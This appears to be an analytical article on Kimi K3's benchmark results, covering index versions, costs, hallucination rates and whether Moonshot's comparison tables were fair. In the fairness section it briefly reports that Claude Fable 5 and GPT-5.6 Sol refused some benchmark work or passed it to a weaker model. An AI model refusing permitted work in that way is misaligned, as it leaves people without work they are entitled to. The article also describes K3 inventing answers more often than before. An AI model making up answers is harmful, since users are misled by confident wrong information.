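AA-Briefcase tests longer and messier work. It was not part of version 4.1 of the index, so it did not affect K3's score of 57, but K3's score on it is probably the model's most impressive result from Artificial Analysis. Industry experts built several simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, with thousands of files such as Slack messages, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and board papers. The model has to find the relevant information in these files and use it to produce work such as a presentation or a mock-up of an app's interface.

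K3 came second, with a rating of 1,543 in the results of 21 July, behind Fable 5 (1,574) and ahead of Sol (1,501). Opus 4.8 was far behind at 1,347. Artificial Analysis combines three measures in that rating:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the experts' pass-or-fail checks met | 51% | 56% | 41.8% |
| Rating for quality of analysis | 1,754 | 1,744 | not given |
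| Rating for presentation | 1,471 | not given | 1,660 |

K3 found the right facts and analysed them about as well as Fable 5 did, but AI judges rated its slides and reports lower on appearance than Sol's, and slightly lower than Opus 4.8's (1,492). This is a little surprising, because K3 had just come first in a public vote on web pages.

Only about a fifth of the weight in version 4.1 of the index was on tests with private questions or answers, so any high score could reflect training on public tasks. That is a weak explanation for K3's results in office work, because K3 also came second on AA-Briefcase, which no company could have trained its model on because the tasks are private. Training on public tasks may still have helped K3 on Terminal-Bench or the science questions.

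### First on AutomationBench-AA

K3 came first on only one test in these results, AutomationBench-AA, where it scored 53%. This test wasn't part of version 4.1 either. Zapier, whose software connects other companies' apps, wrote the tasks, which take place in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Jira. A model might have to update a customer record and notify the right colleague, and it has to work out which of the programs' functions to call.

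Each task has objectives the model must achieve and guardrails it must not break. The score is the share of objectives achieved, or zero if the model breaks any guardrail. Artificial Analysis introduced the zero-score rule in its own version of the benchmark. The rule makes sense for office software, where completing the rest of a task doesn't make up for sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

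K3's 53% is an average score that includes partial credit, not the share of workflows it finished. GPT-6 Astra led the same test in September with 68.5%, but it completed every objective without breaking a guardrail in only 41.6% of workflows. By then, Grok 4.6 (66.7%) and GLM-5.3 (62.2%) had also scored well above K3's July result.

### More right answers, and a higher hallucination rate

K3's accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 46%, up from 33% for K2.6, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%.

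The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only in part or declined to answer. It measures how often the model makes something up when it doesn't have the right answer. A model that knew almost everything could still have a hallucination rate of 100% if it guessed at the few questions it couldn't answer.

Applying the rates to 100 questions gives these results:

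| Per 100 questions | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 46 |
| Wrong | 26 | 28 |
| Partial answer or no answer | 41 | 26 |

K3 gave 13 more correct answers than K2.6 and only about two more wrong ones. Its hallucination rate rose so much mainly because it had fewer questions left to get wrong and declined to answer far less often. Excluding partial answers, about 62% of K3's answers were correct, compared with 56% of K2.6's.

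So K3 is more likely than before to answer a factual question correctly, but when it lacks the information, it is also more likely to invent an answer instead of indicating that it doesn't have one. That trade-off is good for trivia but may not be for legal or medical questions, where a confident wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

Artificial Analysis also reports a net score for this test, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores the rest. K3 scored +18 and K2.6 scored +6. In the main index, K3 gained about one point over K2.6 from its higher accuracy and lost about half a point from its higher hallucination rate. Version 4.1 gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding hallucinations, but someone who cares most about models admitting ignorance would choose different weights. Reversing the weights would have raised K3's total by about a tenth of a point and K2.6's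 by much more. K2.6 would then have earned almost half a point more than K3 from this test, instead of about half a point less.

### What third place cost

Artificial Analysis reported that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per index task. That was about half as much as Opus 4.8, a third as much as Fable 5, and 10% less than Sol, but three times as much as GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 44, cost $0.04 per task.

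K3 cost only slightly less per task than Sol, although its price is 60% of Sol's per input token and half of Sol's per output token. If the two had used the same number of tokens, K3 would have cost between $0.52 and $0.62 per task. Assuming that both got similar discounts on repeated input, K3's actual cost suggests that it used at least 50% more tokens than Sol, which offset much of its price advantage.

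K3 used about 132 million output tokens to complete the nine tests, 21% fewer than the 166 million used by its predecessor, K2.6. But Moonshot had raised the price of a million output tokens from $4 to $15, so K3's output cost about $1,980, compared with $664 for K2.6's.

K3 was neither cheap nor fast on long jobs. An AA-Briefcase task cost $10.57 on average, more than with Opus 4.8, and took 56.4 minutes, about two and a half times as long as with Fable 5. K3 took 83 turns per task, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for Sol. Moonshot's own service also generated text slowly.

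K3's 120,000 output tokens per task account for only $1.80 of the $10.57. Nearly all the rest must be input, because the model reprocesses the accumulated files and history at every turn. Moonshot discounts previously processed input by 90%, but the cost still adds up over 83 turns. A company that wants K3 for long projects should test it on some of its own, since the $0.94 average could be far below what it would pay.

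### Do agentic tests count for too much?

Three agentic tests (GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and the banking test) make up half of the weight in version 4.1, and SciCode brings the share for agentic work and coding to 58%. The index may therefore be a poor guide for someone who mainly uses a model to explain things, edit prose or answer questions in Spanish. It is almost entirely in English, contains no images in this version, and doesn't test writing quality.

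Artificial Analysis argued for the shift on the grounds that the new agentic tests are closer to real work and better at separating the leading models. It dropped IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, because the best models' scores on it had become too similar. Earlier in the year, VentureBeat described the same problem with older tests, on which nearly every leading model scored so high that the results no longer helped companies choose between them.

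That is a good reason to drop an easy test but a weaker reason to give a hard one more weight, because a test can separate models very well on something a particular user never does. Artificial Analysis's better argument is that companies increasingly use models for this kind of work, and a benchmark of exam questions would be misleading for those companies.

K3 would still rank third if GDPval-AA, the most heavily weighted test, were removed and the other weights were scaled up to fill the gap. With the July ratings, Fable 5 would have about 59 points, Sol 58, K3 57, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 about 56 each. But K3's lead over the two older models would shrink to less than half a point, which is smaller than the rounding error in the calculation. Giving more weight to other tests could put K3 below both of them. Putting K3 above Fable 5 would take a much bigger change.

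### The same model on different versions

Index scores are only comparable within one version of the index. In April, on version 4.0, K2.6 scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In June, on version 4.1, K2.6 scored 43 and GPT-5.5 scored 55. The models had not changed, but the gap between them had doubled from six points to twelve. Version 4.1 gave more weight to agentic work that K2.6 was worse at.

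Moonshot's K3 scored 13 points higher than K2.6 on the same version of the index. K2.6's score of 54 from April and K3's 57 from July are only 3 points apart because they come from different versions.

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* lists the model at 44 points on version 4.3 of the index, which came out in September. Artificial Analysis' announcement of that version also had K3 at 44, tied with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight models. K2.6 scored 44 in July, but on an earlier version, so the two scores can't be compared directly. The new version lowered K3's score without any decline in the model, and it also lowered Fable 5's from 60 to 50 and Sol's from 59 to 47.

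Artificial Analysis had made the index harder in two steps. Version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released on 4 September, dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had mastered it, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. GDP.pdf tests reasoning about long professional documents and gives credit only for answers that meet every criterion. Version 4.3 introduced a harder Terminal-Bench and replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA. K3's average cost per task rose to $2.00, which seems to be mostly because the tasks had become longer.

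K3 had come first or second in July on two of the added tests, yet the gap between it and Fable 5 grew from three points to six. The other changes must have lowered K3's score relative to Fable 5's by more than those two tests raised it. The harder Terminal-Bench is a likely cause, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm that. The small gap in July therefore depended partly on which tests the index included that month.

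Raschka (2026) records index scores in a gallery of open models. He warns that a difference between totals from two versions of the index may come from the tests as well as from the models, so he keeps the totals for different versions in separate fields and dates each copy.

### K3's later rank, and K3.1 Pro

K3 held third place for about eight days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and by early August it led the index with 63 points. In September, K3 ranked seventh at best on version 4.3 of the index, behind Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

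K3 has no comparable rank today. The index moved to version 5.0 in October, with a mostly new set of tests, and Artificial Analysis shows no score on that version for K3 at max effort. It lists only a low-effort score of 17, which is below the median of 23 for open-weight models of similar size. That score can't be compared with the 57 from July because both the tests and the effort setting are different. Artificial Analysis now labels K3 as deprecated and recommends its successor, K3.1 Pro.

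Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It is K3 with more post-training, which means further training on particular skills after a model has learned from a huge body of text. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gave its index score as 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all had 53. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) said it would almost certainly be the top open-weight model once Moonshot released the weights, promised for 4 November.

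The index was then on version 4.3.2, which differed from 4.3 only in how Artificial Analysis judged and fitted some of the ratings. K3's 44 can therefore be fairly compared with K3.1 Pro's score, which was 11 points higher three months later. K3.1 Pro also costs less than K3, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. K3's July scores were evidently not the best Moonshot could get from the model.

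Like K3's rank, K3.1 Pro's depended on how places were counted. TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* put the new model fourth out of 215, although Willison found only one model with a higher score. The list probably counted several effort settings of Opus 5.5 separately. By 17 November, K3.1 Pro was no longer second by either count, because OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had taken that place.

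## Did K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Moonshot's own comparisons?

Yes, K3 beat each model on nearly every test. In the table that Moonshot AI published with the weights in late July 2026, K3 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on 43 of 45 benchmarks, and higher than GPT-5.5 on 42 of the 44 where both have scores. Few of those leads are one point or less, but only about a third are five points or more.

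Here are 15 of the 45 benchmarks, including those K3 lost. Higher scores are better on all of them. Humanity's Last Exam has two scores, the first without tools and the second with them.

| Test | What it asks | Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Make substantial changes to real software projects | 67.5 | 59.0 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| FrontierSWE | Build or speed up large programs | 81.2 | 66.7 | 64.9 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
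| SWE-Marathon | Finish extremely long software jobs | 42.0 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Do computing jobs by typing commands | 88.3 | 84.6 | 83.4 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 91.2 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| MCPMark-Verified | Work in other software through connected tools | 94.5 | 76.4 | 92.9 | 87.4 | 92.9 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Complete jobs that involve several applications | 76.5 | 76.2 | 73.5 | 77.9 | 74.9 |
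| JobBench | Do tasks from professional jobs | 54.3 | 48.4 | 38.3 | 57.4 | 45.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer through its screen | 58.3 | 55.7 | 49.5 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| OfficeQA Pro | Answer questions from a large set of scanned documents | 63.3 | 63.9 | 60.9 | 69.9 | 63.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 93.5 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 23.4 | 20.9 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
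| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions | 43.5 / 56.0 | 49.8 / 57.9 | 41.4 / 52.2 | 53.3 / 63.0 | 44.5 / 58.0 |
| WorldVQA | Name the particular thing in a picture | 51.0 | 39.1 | 38.5 | 56.7 | 41.8 |
| MMVU | Answer expert-level questions about videos | 82.1 | 79.2 | 81.7 | no score | 81.2 |

### Counting the wins

K3 lost to Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam and OfficeQA Pro. Against GPT-5.5 it lost on CritPt and tied on GPQA Diamond.

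Moonshot reported two scores for each of five benchmarks, one with tools and one without. The count below gives K3 a win if it led on one score and led or tied on the other, and a loss if it trailed on one and trailed or tied on the other. K3 therefore gets a win over GPT-5.5 on ZeroBench, a set of very hard picture puzzles, where both scored 41 with Python and K3 led 23 to 22 without it.

| Group | Tests | Against Opus 4.8 | Against GPT-5.5 | Against Fable 5 | Against GPT-5.6 Sol |
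|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and knowledge | 4 | 3 won, 1 lost | 2 won, 1 lost, 1 tied | 2 won, 2 lost | 1 won, 3 lost |
| Coding | 9 | 9 won | 9 won | 3 won, 6 lost | 7 won, 2 lost |
| Agentic | 22 | 21 won, 1 lost | 21 won | 8 won, 12 lost | 16 won, 5 lost |
| Vision | 10 | 10 won | 10 won | 2 won, 5 lost, 1 split | 6 won, 4 lost |
| Total | 45 | 43 won, 2 lost | 42 won, 1 lost, 1 tied | 15 won, 25 lost, 1 split | 30 won, 14 lost |

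The totals for GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Sol add up to less than 45 because Moonshot had no scores for them on some tests. The split result is on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images. K3 beat Fable 5 on the version without Python but lost on the version with it.

The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives different counts, with K3 winning 30 out of 35 comparisons against Opus 4.8, 19 against Sol and 12 against Fable 5. Those counts are correct for the shorter table in Moonshot AI's launch post of 16 July, which listed some benchmarks twice, once with tools and once without.

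K3 had five losses to Opus 4.8 in the launch table but only two in the model card, partly because Humanity's Last Exam went from counting as two losses to counting as one. Two more losses disappeared because Moonshot raised K3's scores on Toolathlon, from 73.2 to 76.5, and on APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and law tasks, from 37.6 to 41.0. The new APEX-Agents score comes from an outside leaderboard. Moonshot gave no reason in the model card for the Toolathlon change.

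The model-card table also has 16 benchmarks that weren't in the launch table, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on all of them. Moonshot dropped one benchmark from the launch table, an internal test called DECK-Bench, which K3 had also won. If Moonshot had added the new tests without revising the two scores, K3 would have had 41 wins out of 45 against Opus 4.8 and 40 out of 44 against GPT-5.5. The score revisions therefore improved K3's strong record only slightly.

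K3 won 30 of 44 tests against Sol, many by wide margins, but Moonshot and Artificial Analysis both ranked Sol higher overall. A win count can differ from an overall ranking because it gives every test the same weight, so it depends heavily on which tests are in the table, and almost half of these are agentic. Scaling01 argued on similar grounds that Moonshot's results couldn't establish that K3 was better overall than Opus 4.8 or Sol, though they put its coding on a par with the leading American models.

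That objection applies less to the comparison with the two older models, because K3 beat both in every coding and vision test. Reweighting those groups wouldn't change the overall result, and only a table made up largely of hard academic questions would.

### Coding

K3 had its widest coding lead over Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, where it scored 81.2, compared with 66.7 for Opus 4.8 and 64.9 for GPT-5.5. The benchmark's tasks are large. In one, described in *Harness-of-Harness* (2026), the model has to write a new version of Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code, in the language Zig and match the original's commands and output. The paper used 15 of the 17 tasks in the benchmark's first release, and most of those 15 involve improving performance.

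K3's 81.2% is a "dominance" score, not the share of tasks it completed. Dominance seems to be the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. CodeSOTA's *FrontierSWE* lists dominance scores for 11 models, not including K3, Fable 5 or GLM-5.2. Those scores average almost exactly 50%, as they would if every win for one model were a loss for another. Opus 4.8 scored 83% in that list and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Both score much lower in Moonshot's table, presumably because it includes stronger models.

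A model that did slightly better than its rivals on every task would get a very high dominance score. So K3's lead is good evidence that it usually did better than the older models, but it doesn't show how much better its programs were. (The benchmark's second version, from September, replaced this measure with an average score per task, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*.)

K3 and GPT-5.5 were effectively tied on DeepSWE, at 67.5 and 67.0, while Opus 4.8 was well behind at 59.0. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as 113 original tasks in 91 active open-source projects. The company Datacurve wrote the tasks, and a program checks whether the changed software behaves correctly, regardless of how the model wrote the code. K3's half-point lead is equivalent to about half of one task, and margins of error on the DeepSWE leaderboard can be several points. In the leaderboard's standard harness,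 K3 scored slightly lower, at 67.3.

K3 scored 77.8 on ProgramBench, which tests whether models can write complex programs from start to finish. That was the highest score of any model in the table, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 71.9 and GPT-5.5 at 70.8. Memorised answers are a poor explanation for the result. The best models eventually scored close to 100% on older coding tests, which mostly involved fixing bugs, possibly because the problems were in their training data. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* lists ProgramBench and DeepSWE among the newer tests that are unlikely to have this problem.

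K3's largest lead over GPT-5.5 in the table was on SWE-Marathon, where it scored 42.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 14.0. It led Opus 4.8 by only two points. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark, which consists of 20 jobs, with an average attempt using 27.2 million tokens. Each job is worth five points, so K3 beat Opus 4.8 by less than half a job and GPT-5.5 by between five and six. The gap with GPT-5.5 is too big to dismiss as chance, but Moonshot didn't specify in its notes which harness GPT-5.5 used, so it is hard to know how much of the gap came from the model.

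Two other benchmarks test whether a model can do AI research. In PostTrainBench, the model tries to improve a small language model by training it further. K3 scored 2.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 and 8.2 points higher than GPT-5.5. On MLS-Bench-Lite, which covers a range of machine-learning research, K3 led Opus 4.8 by 5.5 points and GPT-5.5 by 12.8.

K3's smallest coding lead over Opus 4.8 was on Moonshot's own test, Kimi Code Bench 2.0, where K3 scored 72.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 71.7. The benchmark has 80 tasks, so the gap is about one task. A lead that small gives little reason to suspect that Moonshot designed the test to favor K3.

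K3 at "high" effort matched Opus 4.8's score at "max" on this benchmark for roughly a third of the price, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report. On Moonshot AI's chart, K3 at max cost about $4 per task, while Fable 5 scored four points higher and cost more than $10.

### Twenty-four hours of kernel optimization

Outside the 45 benchmarks, Moonshot also ran a coding contest on GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on graphics chips. A faster kernel lets the same chip do more work.

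Each model worked alone in an identical sandbox for up to 24 hours. It could measure where a kernel was losing time, rewrite the code, test the new version and try again. Moonshot AI ran four tasks, using Nvidia's Hopper chips and chips from another manufacturer.

Moonshot reported that K3 was substantially better than Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it "performed competitively" with Fable 5. A third party ran Fable 5, and Moonshot warned that some of Fable 5's results might include fallback answers.

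Neurohive gives K3's results for all four kernels:

- AttnRes, which lets a layer of the model draw on the output of much earlier layers. K3 cut its running time from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds, making it about two and a half times as fast.
- KDA, a form of attention (the mechanism that relates tokens to one another) designed to stay cheap on long texts. K3 cut the running time by 73.6%, which makes the kernel almost four times as fast.
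- DSA, which saves work by attending to only some of the tokens. K3 cut the running time by 55.1%.
- MLA, which compresses what the model has to remember about earlier tokens. K3's version reached more than half of the chip's maximum calculating speed.

These gains are impressive, and running time is a much more objective measure than a judge's opinion of an essay. But most of the models sometimes used less precise arithmetic to save time, which Moonshot accepted if the results stayed within a set tolerance.

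The choice of tasks is a bigger concern, because AttnRes and KDA are parts of K3's own architecture and K3 also uses a version of MLA. Moonshot's engineers had been working on such kernels for months, and K3 may well have trained on similar code. The test is a fair measure of how useful K3 is to Moonshot, which used an early version for most of the team's kernel work late in development. It is weaker evidence that K3 would beat Opus 4.8 by as much on another company's kernels.

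### Agentic work

On BrowseComp, K3 scored 91.2, about seven points above Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and higher than Fable 5 or Sol. It missed a little over half as many questions as either older model. K3 used a technique that condenses the search history when it gets too long. Without it, K3 scored 90.4, still six points ahead of both. K3 also led on two other tests of online research, although its lead over Opus 4.8 was under three points on each.

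Results were much less even on tests of how well models use other software. Several of these tests rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside programs. On MCPMark, K3 beat GPT-5.5 by only 1.6 points but beat Opus 4.8 by 18.1, its largest lead over that model in the table, apparently because Opus 4.8 did badly. On MCP-Atlas, which also uses MCP, all six models scored between 82.6 and 84.7, and K3 led Opus 4.8 by three tasks out of 500.

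K3's least secure win is on Toolathlon, where the model card lists K3 at 76.5 and Opus 4.8 at 76.2. K3's original score of 73.2 would have put it three points behind Opus 4.8 and slightly behind GPT-5.5.

K3 also beat both models on AutomationBench, scoring 30.8 against 27.2 for Opus 4.8 and 22.7 for GPT-5.5. These scores aren't comparable with the 53% that Artificial Analysis gave K3, because Moonshot used a different version of the benchmark, with 600 public tasks and the original scoring rules.

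K3's clearest win in professional work was on JobBench, where it scored 54.3, 5.9 points above Opus 4.8 and 16 above GPT-5.5. It also beat both models in the two sets of ratings from Artificial Analysis, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase. It led both models by 1.3 to 2.5 points on APEX-Agents and on Agents' Last Exam, a set of difficult professional tasks.

Moonshot added four legal and financial benchmarks to the model card. K3 won all four against both models, with very different margins:

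| Test | Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey Lab-AA (legal work) | 94.6 | 91.1 | 86.3 |
| CorpFin v2 (corporate finance documents) | 71.6 | 66.7 | 68.4 |
| Finance Agent v2 (financial research) | 54.4 | 53.9 | 51.8 |
| Legal Research Bench | 44.2 | 43.8 | 40.4 |

A law firm choosing between K3 and Opus 4.8 could not learn much from the last line. The Harvey result is more useful, but the 94.6 is the share of individual grading criteria met, and legal work can meet most of its criteria and still contain a serious mistake.

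In OSWorld 2.0, the model looks at a computer screen and uses the mouse and keyboard. K3 scored 58.3, ahead of Opus 4.8 (55.7) and GPT-5.5 (49.5) but behind Fable 5 (66.1) and Sol (62.6). On the older OSWorld-Verified, K3 scored 84.8 and was within two points of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sol, so the older test had become too easy to show how far apart the leading models were.

K3 lost on only one agentic benchmark, OfficeQA Pro, where Opus 4.8 scored 0.6 points higher. Moonshot provided the documents for that test as images, so the models had to read the pages without searchable text.

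### Reasoning and knowledge

This is the only group in which K3 was not clearly ahead of both older models. K3 beat both on only one of the group's four tests, the long-document test AA-LCR, where it scored 74.7, seven points above Opus 4.8 but only 0.4 above GPT-5.5.

On GPQA Diamond, K3 and GPT-5.5 both scored 93.5. Opus 4.8 scored 91.0, which is about five fewer correct answers out of 198.

K3 lost most clearly to Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. Without tools, K3 scored 43.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 49.8. With tools, the gap shrank from 6.3 points to 1.9. K3 apparently has less relevant knowledge than Opus 4.8, or is worse at reasoning from it, but makes up most of the difference when it can look things up and run calculations. K3 beat GPT-5.5 both with and without tools.

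The order was reversed on CritPt, where K3 beat Opus 4.8 by 2.5 points and lost to GPT-5.5 by 3.7. The test has 70 problems, so those gaps amount to about two and three problems. Sol's lead of almost nine points over K3 is harder to attribute to chance.

Moonshot acknowledged this weakness in its technical report, naming research-level reasoning as the main area for improvement, according to Neurohive. Later in the year, *K2-Horizon* (2026) reported the same weakness in another open-weight model, which came close to proprietary models on agentic tasks but still had its main gap on Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt.

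### Vision

K3 beat both models on all ten vision tests, but its margins over GPT-5.5 were often tiny. WorldVQA was the exception, with K3 scoring 51.0, about 12 points more than either older model. Moonshot used a version of the test that makes a model answer even if it isn't sure, so the score mostly reflects how many people, places and objects the model can recognise.

On PerceptionBench, Moonshot's own test of basic visual skills, K3 scored 11.3 points higher than Opus 4.8 and 2.7 points higher than GPT-5.5, but Sol came first.

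The MMVU result is more typical, with K3 leading Opus 4.8 by 2.9 points and GPT-5.5 by 0.4. K3 also led GPT-5.5 by less than one point on Video-MME, another video-understanding test, and on MMMU-Pro. K3 was clearly better than Opus 4.8 on images and video, but on many tasks a user would be unlikely to notice a difference from GPT-5.5.

Some of K3's leads shrank when the models could use tools. On MathVision, a set of math problems with diagrams, K3 beat Opus 4.8 by 7.6 points when neither could run code. With Python, the lead fell to 0.7 points because both models got more than 97% right. The smaller figure is more relevant to the many people who use these models with Python.

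### How much of the tally rests on small leads?

The wins are sorted by size below. For the five benchmarks with two scores, the lead is the average of the two. GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase are on a separate line because they use ratings, and a rating point isn't equivalent to a point on the other benchmarks.

| Size of K3's lead | Against Opus 4.8 | Against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large: 5 points or more | 13 | 15 |
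| Small: more than 1 point but less than 5 | 24 | 19 |
| Negligible: 1 point or less | 4 | 6 |
| Ratings | 2 | 2 |
| Total wins | 43 | 42 |

K3's leads over Opus 4.8 are negligible on Toolathlon, MCP-Atlas, Finance Agent and Legal Research Bench. Its leads over GPT-5.5 are negligible on DeepSWE, AA-LCR, MMMU-Pro, ZeroBench, Video-MME and MMVU. If K3 had lost all of these comparisons, it would still have won 39 of 45 tests against Opus 4.8 and 36 of 44 against GPT-5.5.

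Some of the leads labelled small are also too narrow to show which model is better, such as the two-point lead on SWE-Marathon, which amounts to less than half a job. But chance can't explain the overall record. If K3 and Opus 4.8 were equally good, K3 would win about half the tests, or around 22 or 23.

A systematic advantage could explain much more of K3's near-sweep than luck could, because it would push many scores in the same direction. If K3's scores were all three points too high relative to its rivals', perhaps because Moonshot had chosen harnesses that suited K3 better, taking three points off every K3 score except the two ratings would leave it with 25 wins out of 45 against Opus 4.8 and 21 out of 44 against GPT-5.5. That is a harsh assumption, since outside organisations measured K3 on a good number of these tests.

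## Were Moonshot's comparisons fair?

Moonshot's comparisons with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were mostly fair. Other organisations scored every model on ten of the 45 tests, and K3 beat both of these older models on all ten. Many of the remaining scores come from runs that used different software, chips or versions of a test. The comparisons with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the least reliable, because those two models refused some of the work or handed it to a weaker model.

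### Different harnesses

Moonshot often ran K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code, and compared the result with scores that rivals had earned in other software. The notes to Moonshot AI's model card give these origins for the nine coding tests:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Kimi Code | Official leaderboard | Official leaderboard |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Kimi Code | Artificial Analysis, in Terminus 2 | OpenAI, in Codex |
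| ProgramBench | Kimi Code | Vals AI, a testing company | Vals AI |
| FrontierSWE | Kimi Code | Official results | Official results |
| SWE-Marathon | Claude Code | Claude Code | Not stated |
| PostTrainBench | Claude Code | Official results | Official results |
| MLS-Bench-Lite | Kimi Code | Claude Code | Codex |
| SciCode | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 | Kimi Code | Claude Code | Codex |

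In *Technical report offers many numbers, but cross-harness ranking is unsafe* (2026), a summary of K3's technical report, the browser company Tabbit objects to ranking models tested in different harnesses. The objection is reasonable because a harness determines which files a model sees, how it learns about errors and when the run stops, and a company that builds both the harness and the model can fit one to the other.

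Kimi Code barely changed K3's score on DeepSWE. K3 scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent, the leaderboard's own harness. Even the lower score is just above GPT-5.5's 67.0, but *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports a margin of error of six points either way for GPT-5.5. K3 leads Opus 4.8 by more than eight points in either harness.

On Kimi Code Bench 2.0, K3 scored 73.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 72.9 in Moonshot's Kimi Code. Moonshot put the lower score in its table. Kimi Code therefore raised K3's score by 0.2 points on one test and lowered it by 0.8 on the other. Two tests are too few to rule out a bigger effect elsewhere, but neither difference is close to the three-point advantage that would have reduced K3's near-sweep to a roughly even record.

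K3 and Opus 4.8 ran in the same harness on at least five tests. K3 scored higher on four of them, by 8.3 points on DeepSWE, 3.2 on SpreadsheetBench 2, and 2.0 each on SWE-Marathon and Kimi Code Bench. It scored 0.6 points lower on OfficeQA Pro. All of these tests except DeepSWE used Claude Code, which Anthropic builds for its own models.

In a private test, Moonshot also had reviewers compare web pages that the two models made in Claude Code, without knowing which model made each page. According to Tabbit, K3 won 58.6% of the comparisons, tied 13.8% and lost 27.6%. Counting each tie as half a win gives K3 65.5%, almost exactly the 66% predicted by the two models' scores in the Frontend Code Arena's public vote. The sample may have been as small as 29 comparisons, since 17 wins, 4 ties and 8 losses would produce those percentages.

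K3's large leads over Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, ProgramBench and MLS-Bench-Lite have no such check. On MLS-Bench-Lite, K3, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each ran in their own company's harness. That is a sensible comparison for a customer, who would probably use Claude with Claude Code, but it can't separate the quality of the model from the quality of the harness.

### Borrowed scores

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot gave each rival its best score across harnesses, so it didn't favor Kimi K3 by choosing low scores from other sources. For example, it gave GLM-5.2 the 82.7 it had scored in Claude Code rather than the 81.0 it had scored in Terminus 2. SemiAnalysis lists both scores.

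Moonshot missed some slightly higher scores for competing models. The Executive Brief's *GLM-5.2 crushes GPT-5.5 on long-horizon coding, costs 1/6th on API* lists Opus 4.8 at 85.0 and GPT-5.5 at 84.0, compared with 84.6 and 83.4 in Moonshot's table. K3's 88.3 is higher than all four. More seriously, Artificial Analysis had tested K3 on Terminal-Bench for its own index, but Moonshot didn't print that score beside the ones it borrowed for the Claude models.

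Several rivals have higher scores in K3's table than in earlier publications:

| Test | Rival | Earlier score | Score in K3's table | K3's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | Opus 4.8 | 63.8 | 71.9 | 77.8 |
| ProgramBench | GPT-5.5 | 69.1 | 70.8 | 77.8 |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 | Opus 4.8 | 67.4 | 71.7 | 72.9 |
| MCP-Atlas | Opus 4.8 | 81.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.5 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 84.2 |
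| PostTrainBench | GPT-5.5 | 25.0 | 28.4 | 36.6 |
| PostTrainBench | Fable 5 | 30.7 | 41.4 | 36.6 |

The first five earlier scores come from *Kimi K2.7 Code*, Moonshot AI's June announcement of its previous coding model. The 25.0 for GPT-5.5 comes from the Executive Brief, and the 30.7 for Fable 5 comes from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article about GLM-5.2.

Moonshot replaced older scores for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with newer ones that made K3 look worse by comparison, which suggests it wasn't trying to flatter its own model. With the June score for Opus 4.8, K3's lead on Kimi Code Bench would have been 5.5 points instead of 1.2. With the earlier score for Fable 5, K3 would have won PostTrainBench instead of losing it. But the table also shows that the same model's score on the same test can move by eight or ten points when the conditions change, which is more than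 most of K3's leads.

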